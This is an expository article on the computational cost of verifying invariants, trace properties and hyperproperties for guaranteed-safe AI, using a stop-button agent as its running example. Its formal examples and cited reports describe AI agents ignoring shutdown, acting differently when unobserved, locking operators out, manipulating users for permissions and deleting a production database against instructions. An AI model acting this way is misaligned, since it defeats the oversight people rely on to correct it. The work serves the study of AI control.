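# The computational cost of verifying state invariants, trace properties and hyperproperties, and what it means for guaranteed-safe AI

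## What is being verified, and how is the cost measured?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. In model checking, its most automatic branch, a program called a model checker takes a mathematical model of a system and a specification (a requirement written in a formal language) and computes whether the model satisfies the specification. Model checking covers every execution the model allows, whereas testing samples only some of the system's behaviors. The computing time and memory this takes vary enormously with the kind of requirement. To check that a system never enters a bad state, the model checker searches a graph. For some requirements that compare one possible execution with another, no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the time and memory needed.

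These costs matter for a group of AI safety proposals. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems come with quantitative guarantees. Each guarantee would rely on a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings), a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier. The verifier would incur the computational costs because it has to certify that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

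### Models, states and traces

The usual model is a Kripke structure, a finite graph with labels on its nodes. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner 2023) defines it as a set S of states, an initial state s₀, a transition function δ that gives the possible next states of each state, a set AP of atomic propositions (statements that are true or false in each state), and a labelling L that gives the propositions true in each state. A state may have several successors, so the model can leave open what the environment, an operator or the system itself will do next. Every state must have at least one successor, so that all executions are infinite. If a real execution ends, the model represents it as repeating its last state forever.

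Take a supervised AI agent with a stop button. Six atomic statements describe it:

- *link*: the stop channel works
- *stop*: the operator presses stop
- *halt*: the agent has halted
- *task*: the agent's task input, simplified to one bit
- *watched*: somebody is observing the agent
- *act*: the agent takes a consequential action

A trace is the infinite sequence of labels along one execution. Here is one for the agent:

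{link, task}, {link, task, act}, {link, task, stop}, {link, halt}, {link, halt}, …

The operator presses stop at the third step, the agent has halted by the fourth, and the last label repeats forever. A trace contains only labels, and different states can have the same label. The agent might have an internal memory cell that determines whether it will obey the next press of the stop button. Two states that differ only in that cell look identical in a trace until the operator presses stop.

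Even a model with two states has infinitely many traces if each state has a transition to itself and to the other. Model checkers therefore work on the finite graph of states and transitions, and much of the theory of their computational complexity is about how much one can learn from that graph without listing the traces.

### Requirements on states, on traces and on sets of traces

A state invariant is a condition on single states that must hold in every reachable state, meaning every state the system can get to from s₀ through some chain of transitions. For example, "the agent never takes a consequential action while halted" is an invariant because it requires that *halt* and *act* are never both true in a reachable state. Unreachable states where both are true don't violate it.

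Many requirements cannot be judged from a single state. Whether the agent halts in the step after the button press depends on two consecutive states, and whether it ever halts depends on the whole future. Such requirements are trace properties. Formally, a trace property is a set P of acceptable infinite traces, and a system satisfies P if all its traces belong to P.

Leslie Lamport divided such properties informally into safety ("something bad does not happen") and liveness ("something good eventually happens"). Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made liveness exact and stated both notions in terms of finite beginnings of executions:

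- P is a safety property if every execution that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning whatsoever has some continuation that satisfies P.

"The agent has halted one step after any press of stop" is a safety property. Any violation occurs at an identifiable step, and nothing that happens later can undo it. "Every press of stop leads eventually to a halt" is a liveness property. An agent that has ignored the button for a million steps has not yet violated it, since it might halt at the next step. Liveness is therefore a weak guarantee for a stop button, and an engineer would normally add a deadline, which turns the requirement into a safety property.

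Some requirements combine safety and liveness. Suppose that the agent must take no consequential action until the stop channel works, and that the channel must eventually work. The first condition is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof takes the smallest safety property that contains P, then forms a liveness property from P and every trace outside that safety property, so that the only traces in both are those in P. One proves the safety part by an invariance argument (the good condition holds at the start and every step preserves it) and the liveness part by a well-foundedness argument (some quantity keeps falling and cannot fall forever). Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, later showed how to derive the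 two parts from a Büchi automaton for the property. A Büchi automaton is a finite automaton that reads infinite traces and accepts those on which it visits an accepting state infinitely often.

"Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in debates about AI. Dalrymple and colleagues use the word in the broader sense, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, so their "safety specification" may well include liveness properties.

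Other requirements compare traces with each other. One example is that an agent should behave the same way whether or not anybody is observing it. Consider two traces with identical inputs. In one, somebody watches and the agent takes no consequential action. In the other, nobody watches and the agent takes one. A system with only one of these traces meets the requirement, because there is nothing to compare that trace with. A system with both traces violates it. No set P of acceptable traces can express this requirement, because P would have to contain both traces for each single-trace system to pass, and then the system with both would pass too.

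Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, named such requirements and gave them a general definition. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, where each set of traces represents the whole behavior of an acceptable system. A system satisfies the hyperproperty if its own set of traces is one of these sets. Every trace property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P, so hyperproperties extend trace properties. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of requiring the mean response time over all executions to be less than 1 second. This is not a trace property, because a slow execution is acceptable only if enough of the others are fast. It would be a trace property if the limit applied to the mean response time in each execution.

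Engineers take for granted that removing some of a system's possible behaviours never breaks a trace property, since a subset of acceptable traces is still acceptable. But it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. The set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is. Removing the first two options leaves a program that always prints the secret.

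### LTL and HyperLTL

To feed a requirement to a model checker, one has to write it in a formal language. For trace properties the standard choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for program verification in 1977. Its formulas follow this grammar, where a is any atomic statement:

φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

The symbols ¬ and ∧ are the ordinary "not" and "and", from which one defines "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and "exactly when" (↔). X φ ("next") means that φ holds one step later. φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ holds now or at some later step, and that φ holds at every step before that one. Two useful operators are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always") stands for ¬F¬φ: φ never fails. The liveness requirement on the stop button becomes

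G (stop → F halt)

which one reads aloud as "always, if the operator presses stop, then eventually the agent has halted". A model satisfies an LTL formula if all its traces do. The invariant about the halted agent is G ¬(halt ∧ act), and the mixed requirement about the stop channel is (¬act) U link.

The phrase "all its traces" is built into LTL and stays out of sight. HyperLTL brings it into the open. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, put quantifiers over traces in front of an LTL formula:

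φ ::= ∃π. φ | ∀π. φ | ψ

ψ ::= a_π | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

Here π is a variable that stands for a trace, ∀π means "for all traces π" and ∃π means "there is a trace π". A formula can refer to several traces, so each atomic statement is labelled with the trace it describes. For example, act_π is true when the agent acts in trace π. All traces share the same time steps, so X moves every trace forward by one step.

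Write *in* as shorthand for the inputs *link*, *stop* and *task* taken together. A first attempt at "the agent behaves in the same way whether or not anybody is observing it" is

∀π. ∀π′. G (in_π ↔ in_π′) → G (act_π ↔ act_π′)

The formula means that for all traces π and π′, if the two have the same inputs at every step, then the agent acts on π exactly when it acts on π′. These inputs do not include *watched*, so being watched must not affect the agent's actions. They must include *stop* and *link*. Otherwise, an agent would violate the formula by obeying the stop button on one trace and continuing to work on another where nobody had pressed it.

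The formula is strict in another way, since it rules out any agent that makes random choices. A more tolerant version asks only that whatever the agent does, it could also have done unobserved:

∀π. ∃π′. G (¬watched_π′ ∧ (in_π ↔ in_π′) ∧ (act_π ↔ act_π′))

This has the form of noninference, a computer security policy that Clarkson and colleagues and Finkbeiner both use as a standard example. It has a "for all" followed by a "there is", instead of two "for all" quantifiers. Each switch between the two kinds of quantifier is called a quantifier alternation, and the number of alternations in a HyperLTL formula, k, affects the cost of checking it more than any other feature. The prefix ∀∀ has k = 0, both ∀∃ and ∀∀∃ have k = 1, and ∀∃∀ has k = 2.

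HyperLTL can express a large and useful class of hyperproperties, but not all of them. Finkbeiner gives the example of promptness, which requires something to become true on all traces by one common deadline. No HyperLTL formula expresses this. Results about the computation needed to verify HyperLTL formulas therefore don't cover every hyperproperty.

### The scale of costs

Complexity theory measures how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the input size n, and sorts problems into classes by that growth rate. The classes below are the ones that matter for verification, ordered from least to most demanding.

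| Class | Limit for inputs of size n | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| L | memory proportional to log n | room for a few pointers into the input |
| NL | the same memory, with guessing | enough to follow a path through a graph while remembering only the current node and a step count |
| P | time polynomial in n | the usual meaning of "efficient" |
| NP | polynomial time, with guessing | a proposed solution is quick to check |
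| PSPACE | memory polynomial in n | the machine can reuse its memory, so it may run for exponential time |
| EXPSPACE | memory exponential in n | even the working notes can be exponentially long |
| k-EXPSPACE | memory given by k stacked exponentials | 0-EXPSPACE is PSPACE, 1-EXPSPACE is EXPSPACE |
| nonelementary | no fixed k is enough | the stack grows with the input |

"Guessing" means that the machine may choose among several next steps, and that it answers yes if some sequence of choices leads to yes.

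Stacking exponentials makes the required computation grow very quickly. At n = 5, quadratic growth gives 25 units of computation and one exponential gives 2⁵ = 32. Two exponentials give 2³², about 4.3 billion, and three give 2 to the power of 4.3 billion, a number with roughly 1.3 billion digits. Faster hardware helps little, because under two exponentials, going from n = 5 to n = 6 raises the amount from 4.3 billion to about 18 quintillion units. Very small inputs can still be manageable, since three exponentials give only 65,536 at n = 2.

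Nonelementary problems are harder than all of these. A problem is elementary if a stack of exponentials of some fixed height bounds the time needed to solve it on every input, and nonelementary if the height must grow with the input. *Complexity Hierarchies Beyond Elementary* (Schmitz, 2013) describes a classic example from the 1970s, deciding whether two text patterns match the same strings when the patterns may contain "not". The standard method turns each pattern into an automaton, and each "not" can make the automaton exponentially larger, so a pattern with ten nested "not"s can require ten stacked exponentials. According to Finkbeiner, each alternation of trace quantifiers in HyperLTL similarly adds an exponential.

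Theorists describe how much computation a problem requires by calling it "complete" for a class. This means that the problem belongs to the class and that every other problem in the class can be translated into it with little computation. The first condition gives an upper bound, because some algorithm solves the problem within the class's limit. A problem that meets the second condition is called "hard" for the class. This condition gives a lower bound, because any faster method for the problem would give a faster method for every problem in the class.

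Whether a completeness result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm depends on the class. Dawar (2010), in *Complexity Theory*, sets out the chain L ⊆ NL ⊆ P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP, where EXP is exponential time and ⊆ allows neighbouring classes to be equal. He therefore says it is not strictly correct to call a PSPACE-complete problem intractable, though the completeness proof does show that the problem is "structurally difficult". For larger space classes, a theorem guarantees that strictly more problems can be solved with exponentially more memory, so PSPACE is strictly smaller than EXPSPACE, and each k-EXPSPACE is strictly smaller than the next. An EXPSPACE-complete problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

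All these statements are about the worst case. A lower bound means that, for every algorithm, there are arbitrarily large inputs on which it needs at least that much time or memory. The bound does not identify those inputs or show that they include the models engineers care about. It also does not determine how much time or memory verifying any single model takes, because complexity classes describe how these requirements grow with input size.

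### Cost in the size of what?

A model checker takes a model and a formula as inputs. The textbook method for LTL does work roughly proportional to m × 2^f, where m is the size of the model and f is the length of the formula, so the work grows linearly with the model and exponentially with the formula. With a million states and a formula of length 10, that is about a billion units of work. Doubling the model's size doubles this figure, while doubling the formula's length raises it to about a trillion.

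Papers therefore report more than one complexity for the same problem. System complexity measures how the computation required grows with the size of the model when the formula is held fixed. In the LTL example, 2^f is then a constant, so the computation is proportional to m. Combined complexity measures growth in the size of the model and the formula together. System complexity suits the common case of a short requirement and a huge model, but it understates the difficulty when the requirement is long, as a formal definition of harm would presumably be.

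A formula can be hard to check even when the model is trivial. For HyperCTL\*, a more expressive relative of HyperLTL, Clarkson and colleagues proved their lower bound with a model of only two states, so the difficulty comes entirely from the formula. Their upper bounds are towers of exponentials, with one fewer exponential in the size of the model than in the length of the formula.

The choice of measure also explains some apparent contradictions between papers. Finkbeiner lists noninference as a PSPACE problem, while Pacheco (2026), in *OmegaHyper*, a paper about a HyperLTL model checker, describes the complexity of the logic as nonelementary in the number of quantifier alternations. Both are right, because the PSPACE result measures how complexity grows with the size of the model for a fixed formula with one alternation, whereas the nonelementary result measures how it grows with the number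 of alternations.

The size of the model can also mean two things. An explicit model lists all states and transitions. A compact model is a description that can generate this list, such as variables with rules for updating them, interacting components, or program code. The six atomic statements about the supervised agent allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Twenty Boolean (true-or-false) variables allow 2²⁰, about a million, and each further variable doubles the number. A procedure that visits every state once is therefore fast relative to the size of the explicit model but takes time exponential in the size of the compact one, even though the procedure and the system are the same.

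One of Pacheco's test models shows the effect on a small scale. It is a program with three threads that compares a guess with a secret three-bit PIN. Two versions of the program have 349 and 731 states when the model checker attaches the PIN and the choice of the next thread to the transitions as conditions. When it stores these two variables in the states instead, with their 8 × 3 = 24 combinations of values, the counts rise to 3,381 and 9,342. This program handles only a few three-bit numbers, whereas a world model detailed enough to include an AI system, its operators and their surroundings would have too many states for anyone to write out, so it would have to be represented compactly.

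## Which statements about human control need more than a state invariant?

Human control over an AI system may mean that the stop channel is intact, that the agent stops when told to, that it behaves the same whether or not it is observed, or that the operator could still stop it if necessary. For the supervised agent, these four meanings give five requirements, because "could" can be defined in two ways.

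| | In words | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | The stop channel always works | G link | state invariant |
| S2 | Every press of stop leads eventually to a halt | G (stop → F halt) | trace property |
| S3 | If two traces have the same task inputs and the same presses of stop, the agent acts at the same steps on both | ∀π. ∀π′. G ((task_π ↔ task_π′) ∧ (stop_π ↔ stop_π′)) → G (act_π ↔ act_π′) | hyperproperty, k = 0 |
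| S4 | For every trace there is one with the same task inputs on which the operator presses stop and the agent later halts | ∀π. ∃π′. G (task_π ↔ task_π′) ∧ F (stop_π′ ∧ F halt_π′) | hyperproperty, k = 1 |
| S5 | From every reachable state, the operator can bring about a halt | none in LTL or HyperLTL | ability |

The earlier version of this requirement counted *link* among the inputs. S3 leaves it out because *link* is true everywhere under S1. S3 closely follows a security policy called observational determinism, which Finkbeiner describes as making a program appear deterministic to anyone who sees only its low-security inputs and outputs.

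### Five requirements, five kinds

System A has three states. In *running*, only *link* is true. In *pressed*, the operator is also pressing stop, and in *halted*, the channel works and the agent has halted. From *running*, the system either stays there or moves to *pressed*, and from *pressed* it moves to *halted* and remains there. System B has one extra transition, from *pressed* back to *running*, so its agent may ignore the button. Both systems reach the same three states, so they satisfy the same invariants. But S2 holds in A and fails in B, because B allows the trace *running, pressed, running, running, …* with no halt. Therefore, no invariant over the six atomic statements is equivalent to S2.

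No trace property is equivalent to S3, for the reason already given with the watched and the unwatched trace. In labels, each repeated forever, those two traces are:

- w: {link, task, watched}
- u: {link, task, act}

Each run is acceptable alone, and only a system that can produce both violates S3. An evaluator who finds nothing wrong with an unwatched run learns nothing about S3 without a watched run to compare it with.

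S4 needs both "for all" and "there is" quantifiers. Let q be the trace that repeats {link, task} forever, and let r be the trace {link, task}, {link, task, stop}, {link, task, halt}, with the last label repeating. The set {q, r} satisfies S4, because r has the same task inputs as q and shows that a press would have worked. If r is removed, S4 fails. Removing a trace can never make a formula with only "for all" quantifiers fail, so no such formula is equivalent to S4. S4 also fails if we instead add to {q, r} a trace on which *task* is never true and nobody presses stop, because no trace with those task inputs contains a press. Adding a trace can never make a formula with only "there is" quantifiers fail, so no formula of that kind is equivalent to S4 either.

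The "there is" in S4 also limits what testing can establish. Two recorded runs with the same inputs and different actions refute S3, provided the runs can continue with the same inputs. No finite set of recordings can refute S4, because the next recording might contain the missing trace. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) points out that run-time monitors have this limit whenever a requirement demands that certain executions exist, because a monitor cannot determine whether a missing execution will appear later.

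Neither S2 nor S4 implies the other. System B satisfies S4, because the agent sometimes obeys, but violates S2. A system with the single trace q satisfies S2 trivially, because nobody ever presses stop, but violates S4.

No trace property or hyperproperty can express S5. System C is system A with a fourth state, *locked*, in which the agent has locked the operator out of the control room. The label of *locked* is {link}, the same as that of *running*. The system can move from *running* to *locked* and then stays there forever. This adds no new trace, because an execution that ends in *locked* has the same trace as one in which the operator never presses stop. A and C therefore have the same set of traces, so they satisfy the same trace properties and hyperproperties. C satisfies S1, S2, S3 and S4, but it violates S5 because nobody can halt the agent from *locked*, whereas A satisfies S5.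 S5 differs from S4 in requiring that a press can still work from the current state, not just that one could have worked on some trace from the start.

### How the literature describes loss of control

Most published definitions of loss of control describe violations of S5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. The "impossible" case almost exactly negates S5, because the system has reached a state from which people cannot get control back. "Extremely costly" adds a quantity that S5 lacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) speaks of "no clear path to regaining control", which differs from both because a path can exist without anybody knowing of it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper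 on detecting loss of control from public information, quotes a definition by the Institute for Security and Technology that also concerns what people can still do. Under that definition, the operator can no longer prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes, or return the system to a previous safe state. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as the ability to set goals and achieve them, which would extend S5 from halting the agent to every goal that people might choose.

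Small differences in wording can move a definition from one kind to another. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compare two definitions of loss of control. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report also required that there be no clear path back, while the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Their example is a coding AI that wiped a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. They argue that this counts as loss of control under the Code, because the user could not *reliably* direct the system, but not under the report's definition, because regaining control was simple. In the terms used here, the coding AI violated a trace property ("after the instruction, no changes"), but S5 still held.

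A United States bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues also quote, mostly lists things that can go wrong within one execution: the system breaks its operators' rules, alters safety constraints without authorisation, or subverts shutdown mechanisms. These violate invariants and trace properties, and someone could find them in the log of a single run. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as developers losing the ability to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Steering belongs with S5, but prediction is closer to S3. If S3 fails, somebody who knows every task input and every press of stop still cannot predict what the agent will do.

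The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes individual behaviours that could contribute to a loss of control, and these cover the kinds of statement that take less computation to verify. Disabling oversight mechanisms resembles a violation of S1, and continuing to operate despite attempts at shutdown violates S2. S3 is meant to exclude producing different outputs under evaluation and in deployment, but it does so only when the task inputs are identical. The report notes that models now regularly recognise evaluation prompts as tests. An agent that can tell from the prompt whether it is being tested has received different inputs in the two settings, so S3 permits it to behave differently. To catch this, a specification would have to compare tasks that are equivalent in the relevant respects, and somebody would have to define those respects.

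Some descriptions of loss of control fit none of the statements S1 to S5. The Singapore Consensus includes scenarios in which people passively cede control. In these, the button may work perfectly while nobody is willing to press it. Each of S1 to S5 is also either true or false of a system, whereas *Signals in the Noise* treats loss of control as a matter of degree and the Institute for Security and Technology grades warnings from 0 to 5.

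### Formal work on shutdown and corrigibility

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction from the people in charge of it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formalise a version of this for a single shutdown request. The AI makes a decision, the human issues an instruction H (with H = 0 as the request to shut down), the AI makes a second decision, and S records whether it and any subagents it has created have shut down (S = 0). Carey and Everitt distinguish two kinds of obedience:

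- obedience on distribution: P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0
- obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The first condition means that a request followed by no shutdown has probability zero. It is a probabilistic relative of S2 and has the same gap, because an agent that talks its operator out of ever asking satisfies it. In the second condition, do(H = 0) means that the request comes regardless of what the human would otherwise have done. For each run, an otherwise identical run with a request must end in shutdown. This follows the pattern of S4 but is stricter, since S4 requires only some trace on which a press works. A model checker can find the trace that S4 requires only if the modeller has included presses that the real operator might never make.

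Carey and Everitt's full condition, shutdown instructability, requires vigilance and caution as well as obedience. The agent must ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human requests shutdown whenever continuing has a lower expected utility than stopping. Caution means that shutting the agent down must never leave the human with negative expected utility. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, which is one route to the passive loss of control described in the Singapore Consensus. Vigilance and caution both refer to human utility, so no formula over *stop*, *halt* and the other four statements captures them.

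Carey and Everitt connect these conditions to a test of whether the human is really in charge, namely whether the agent would still obey if the human wanted something else. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user instructs. It nevertheless works out what the user values, and shuts down whenever shutdown is needed. If the user instead wanted only to be obeyed, the chatbot would yield an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting it down. They prove that an agent passes the test, under every change of wishes and behaviour that leaves the human vigilant, exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Human control in this sense depends on what the agent would have done in other circumstances, so an agent can have a record of good outcomes without being under human control.

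The informal definition of corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues gave in 2015, which Carey and Everitt quote, has four parts, not all of the same kind. Tolerating attempts to turn the system off corresponds to S2. Repairing a broken stop button, or at least reporting it, is also a trace property, for example G (¬link → F link), which is weaker than S1 because it allows the channel to fail for a while. Preserving the programmers' ability to shut the system down, even as it builds new subsystems, corresponds to S5. The remaining part, that the agent must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers, concerns intent, which labels on traces do not record.

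Other formal work uses a weaker condition. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts an agent as not resisting shutdown if it eventually reaches a shutdown state that it cannot leave. The paper acknowledges that such an agent may resist for a time, and may even influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. S2 has the same weakness.

### What reward functions can express

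In reinforcement learning, developers usually specify what an agent should do through a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. The standard kind is Markovian, meaning that the reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The agent maximises the expected sum of rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call a task expressible if some reward function ranks all policies (rules for choosing actions) in the order the task prescribes. They reject the weaker criterion that the desired policy be optimal, partly because every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward function. The ranking of imperfect policies also matters because training rarely finds the optimum.

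A reward function captures S1 better than it captures the other statements. With a penalty of 1 in every state where *link* is false, the policies that achieve the maximum value, 0, are exactly those under which the channel fails with probability zero.

S2 is harder, because no Markovian reward produces the ranking it requires. Suppose that the operator has pressed stop and that the agent halts at each later step with probability p. If p is above 0, the agent eventually halts with probability 1, and if p is 0, it never halts. S2 therefore ranks all positive values of p equally and puts them above 0. But the expected discounted reward changes continuously with p, so if it is the same for all positive p, it has that value at p = 0 as well. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying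 objectives. It proves more generally that maximizing the probability that an LTL formula is true can express rankings that neither Markovian rewards nor reward machines, which add a finite memory to the reward, can express. Rewards can also express rankings that LTL cannot. For example, they can strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, while LTL cannot because it only sorts executions into true and false.

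No objective that assigns a number to each execution and takes the expected value can score every policy that satisfies S3 above every policy that violates it, however elaborate the scoring. Suppose an agent chooses once, at the start, between always taking consequential actions and never taking any. Both policies satisfy S3, but a policy that tosses a coin between them violates it, because it produces two traces with the same inputs and different actions. The expected score of the coin-tossing policy is the average of the other two scores, so it cannot be lower than both. This argument doesn't apply to objectives that score whole policies, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is tractable to optimise in general.

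Skalse and Abate call requirements like S5 modal tasks. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". They prove that in any one environment some ordinary reward matches a modal task, but that no single reward matches it in all environments unless the task's dependence on the environment makes no difference to how it ranks policies.

For example, suppose people can halt an agent only at its starting point, and the agent can settle in room x or room y. In one building only x has a door back to the start, and in another only y does. If the agent settles in a room and never tries the door, its states and actions are the same in both buildings, so any reward function ranks x against y the same way in both. But S5 ranks x higher in the first building and y higher in the second.

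Constructing the matching reward for one environment requires listing the states from which return is possible. Skalse and Abate object that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which should work in unknown environments. This objection is weaker for guaranteed-safe AI, where the verifier needs a world model anyway. But Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a set of world models, or a probability distribution over them, and a reward built for one model may be wrong for another.

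### Treating control as an invariant after all

In many of these cases, engineers may be able to check an invariant instead, either by adding a variable that records the relevant history or by replacing the requirement with a simpler and stricter one.

The first method is exact for S2. In a model with N states that satisfies S2, the agent halts within N steps of every press, because a longer wait would revisit some state and could then repeat forever. Adding a counter that starts at a press and resets at a halt turns S2 into the invariant that the counter never exceeds N, but it also makes the model larger.

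The method fails for S3, however much history a state records. An invariant over such states is a condition on finite beginnings of single executions, and the traces w and u show that no such condition is equivalent to S3. For example, the history of a watched run does not record what the agent would have done unwatched. Running two copies of the agent side by side recovers an invariant, but it is an invariant of the pair.

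S5 has an exact but less helpful translation. If we label every state from which the operator can bring about a halt as *stoppable*, S5 becomes G stoppable. In system C, every state except *locked* gets the label. But whoever assigns the labels must first work out which states qualify, which was the original problem, and must do so again whenever the model changes.

Conservative proxies are probably the more practical option. A developer could require that the stop channel works, that the agent runs only on listed machines and that it cannot change its own permissions. Stix and colleagues similarly advise restricting an AI system's permissions to the minimum its task needs, because researchers understand the relevant capabilities and propensities poorly. Most such limits are invariants. A proxy that is too strict makes the system less useful but no less safe. For example, S1 rejects an agent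 whose stop channel drops out for a second and recovers. At the extreme, G ¬act guarantees S3 by forbidding every consequential action.

A proxy gives assurance only if it implies the requirement it replaces, and S1 doesn't imply S2 or S5. S1 holds in all three systems, although the agent can ignore the button in B and lock the operator out in C. A further invariant can forbid locked doors once somebody has thought of them, but it leaves open the routes that nobody has thought of, some of which work by influencing the operator. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them additional permissions. An invariant that the agent holds only permissions a human has granted would hold at every step of that process.

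## What does an invariant cost to check, and how much more does a property of single traces cost?

To check S1, that the stop channel always works, a model checker only has to determine whether the system can reach a state where *link* is false. It starts with a list containing only s₀. It repeatedly takes a state off the list, tests whether *link* is true there, and adds every successor that has not already been on the list. If *link* is false in some state, the path from s₀ to that state is a counterexample, which an engineer can replay. If the list empties before the checker finds such a state, the search has covered every reachable state and S1 holds.

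For system A, the search examines three states and four transitions. In general, it examines each reachable state once and follows each transition once, so the time is linear in the size of the explicit model. A model with a million states and ten transitions from each takes about eleven million steps. If the model checker examines states in the order it found them, any counterexample it returns is as short as possible.

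### Why an invariant is NL-complete, and PSPACE-complete on a compact model

This search needs a lot of memory because it records which states it has visited. A machine that can guess needs far less, since it guesses a path from s₀ one state at a time and stores only the current state and the number of steps so far, which for a million states takes about 20 bits each. It can stop after a million steps, because the shortest path to a state never visits any state twice. Finding a violation of S1 is therefore in NL. Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi proved in the late 1980s that swapping the yes and no answers of an NL problem gives another NL problem, so confirming that S1 holds is in NL too.

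The matching lower bound follows easily from the standard NL-complete problem, which asks whether a directed graph has a path from one given node to another. This becomes an invariant check if the model starts at the first node and *link* is false only at the second. Demri and Schnoebelen (2002) point out in *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases* that this kind of translation makes LTL NL-hard even for formulas with a single F and a single atomic statement.

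The same reasoning puts checking an invariant on a compact model in PSPACE, a much larger class. With n Boolean variables there can be 2ⁿ states, so the current state and the step count take n bits each. The guessing machine therefore needs memory proportional to n, and by Savitch's theorem a machine that doesn't guess needs at most about the square of that.

It is also PSPACE-hard, because a compact model can simulate any computer with limited memory. Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (2002), in *A Parametric Analysis of the State Explosion Problem in Model Checking*, simulate a Turing machine that uses k squares of tape. They use k + 2 interacting components: one for the symbol in each square, one for the machine's internal state and one for the position of its head. Each step of the machine becomes one joint transition of the components, and the machine accepts exactly when the model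 can reach a particular configuration. If *link* is false only in that configuration, S1 fails exactly when the machine accepts.

Ten components with 100 states each have 1,000 states between them, but their combination can have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰. For any fixed number k of components with n states each, the checking time is polynomial, roughly nᵏ, but the exponent rises with every component added. Demri and colleagues give strong evidence that no algorithm runs in time f(k) × nᶜ with the same exponent c for every k.

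### Inductive invariants and the tools that look for them

We can prove S1 without visiting the reachable states by finding an inductive invariant. This is a condition Inv on states that is true in s₀, stays true after every transition from a state where it is true, and implies *link*. By induction, Inv is true in every reachable state, and therefore *link* is too.

An inductive invariant is a certificate because someone who distrusts the tool that found it can check the three properties separately, and each check involves at most one transition. On a compact model, each check can be done with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false makes a Boolean formula true. Finding an invariant is usually harder than checking it, and a short one may not exist.

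The requirement often isn't inductive, even when it holds. Suppose the stop channel's controller has two variables, *link* and a hidden maintenance bit. At the start, *link* is true and maintenance is off. The maintenance bit never changes, and the channel can fail only while maintenance is on. S1 holds, but *link* is not an inductive invariant, because the channel can fail in the next step from the unreachable state where *link* is true and maintenance is on. The stronger condition "*link* is true and maintenance is off" is inductive. The methods below differ mainly in how they deal with such unreachable states.

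Decision diagrams avoid them by computing the reachable set exactly. A binary decision diagram is a graph that represents a set of states by testing one variable at a time and sharing identical parts, so a few nodes can represent billions of states. The model checker starts with the set {s₀}, adds all successors of the current set in one operation, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The result is the strongest inductive invariant. However, the diagrams can grow very large, and their size depends heavily on the order of the variables. Ferrara, Liberatore and Schaerf (2010), in *On the size of data structures used in symbolic model checking*, proved that in the worst case no order keeps the growth polynomial, and that several more general data structures don't help either, unless PSPACE equals a much smaller class than theorists expect. They also proved that model checking stays PSPACE-hard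 even after unlimited time spent converting the model into a data structure of polynomial size. There is therefore no general guarantee that preparing one large world model in advance will make it possible to check many LTL requirements against it quickly.

Bounded model checking looks for violations of limited length. It uses a Boolean formula that describes k consecutive transitions from s₀ and adds that *link* is false at the end:

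Init(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬link(xₖ)

Each xᵢ is a full copy of the state variables, so 100 variables and 50 steps give a formula with 5,100 variables. If a SAT solver finds a solution, it is a counterexample. If there is none for any length up to k, the model checker has ruled out only violations within k steps. This proves S1 once k reaches the greatest distance from s₀ to any reachable state, which can be close to 2ⁿ.

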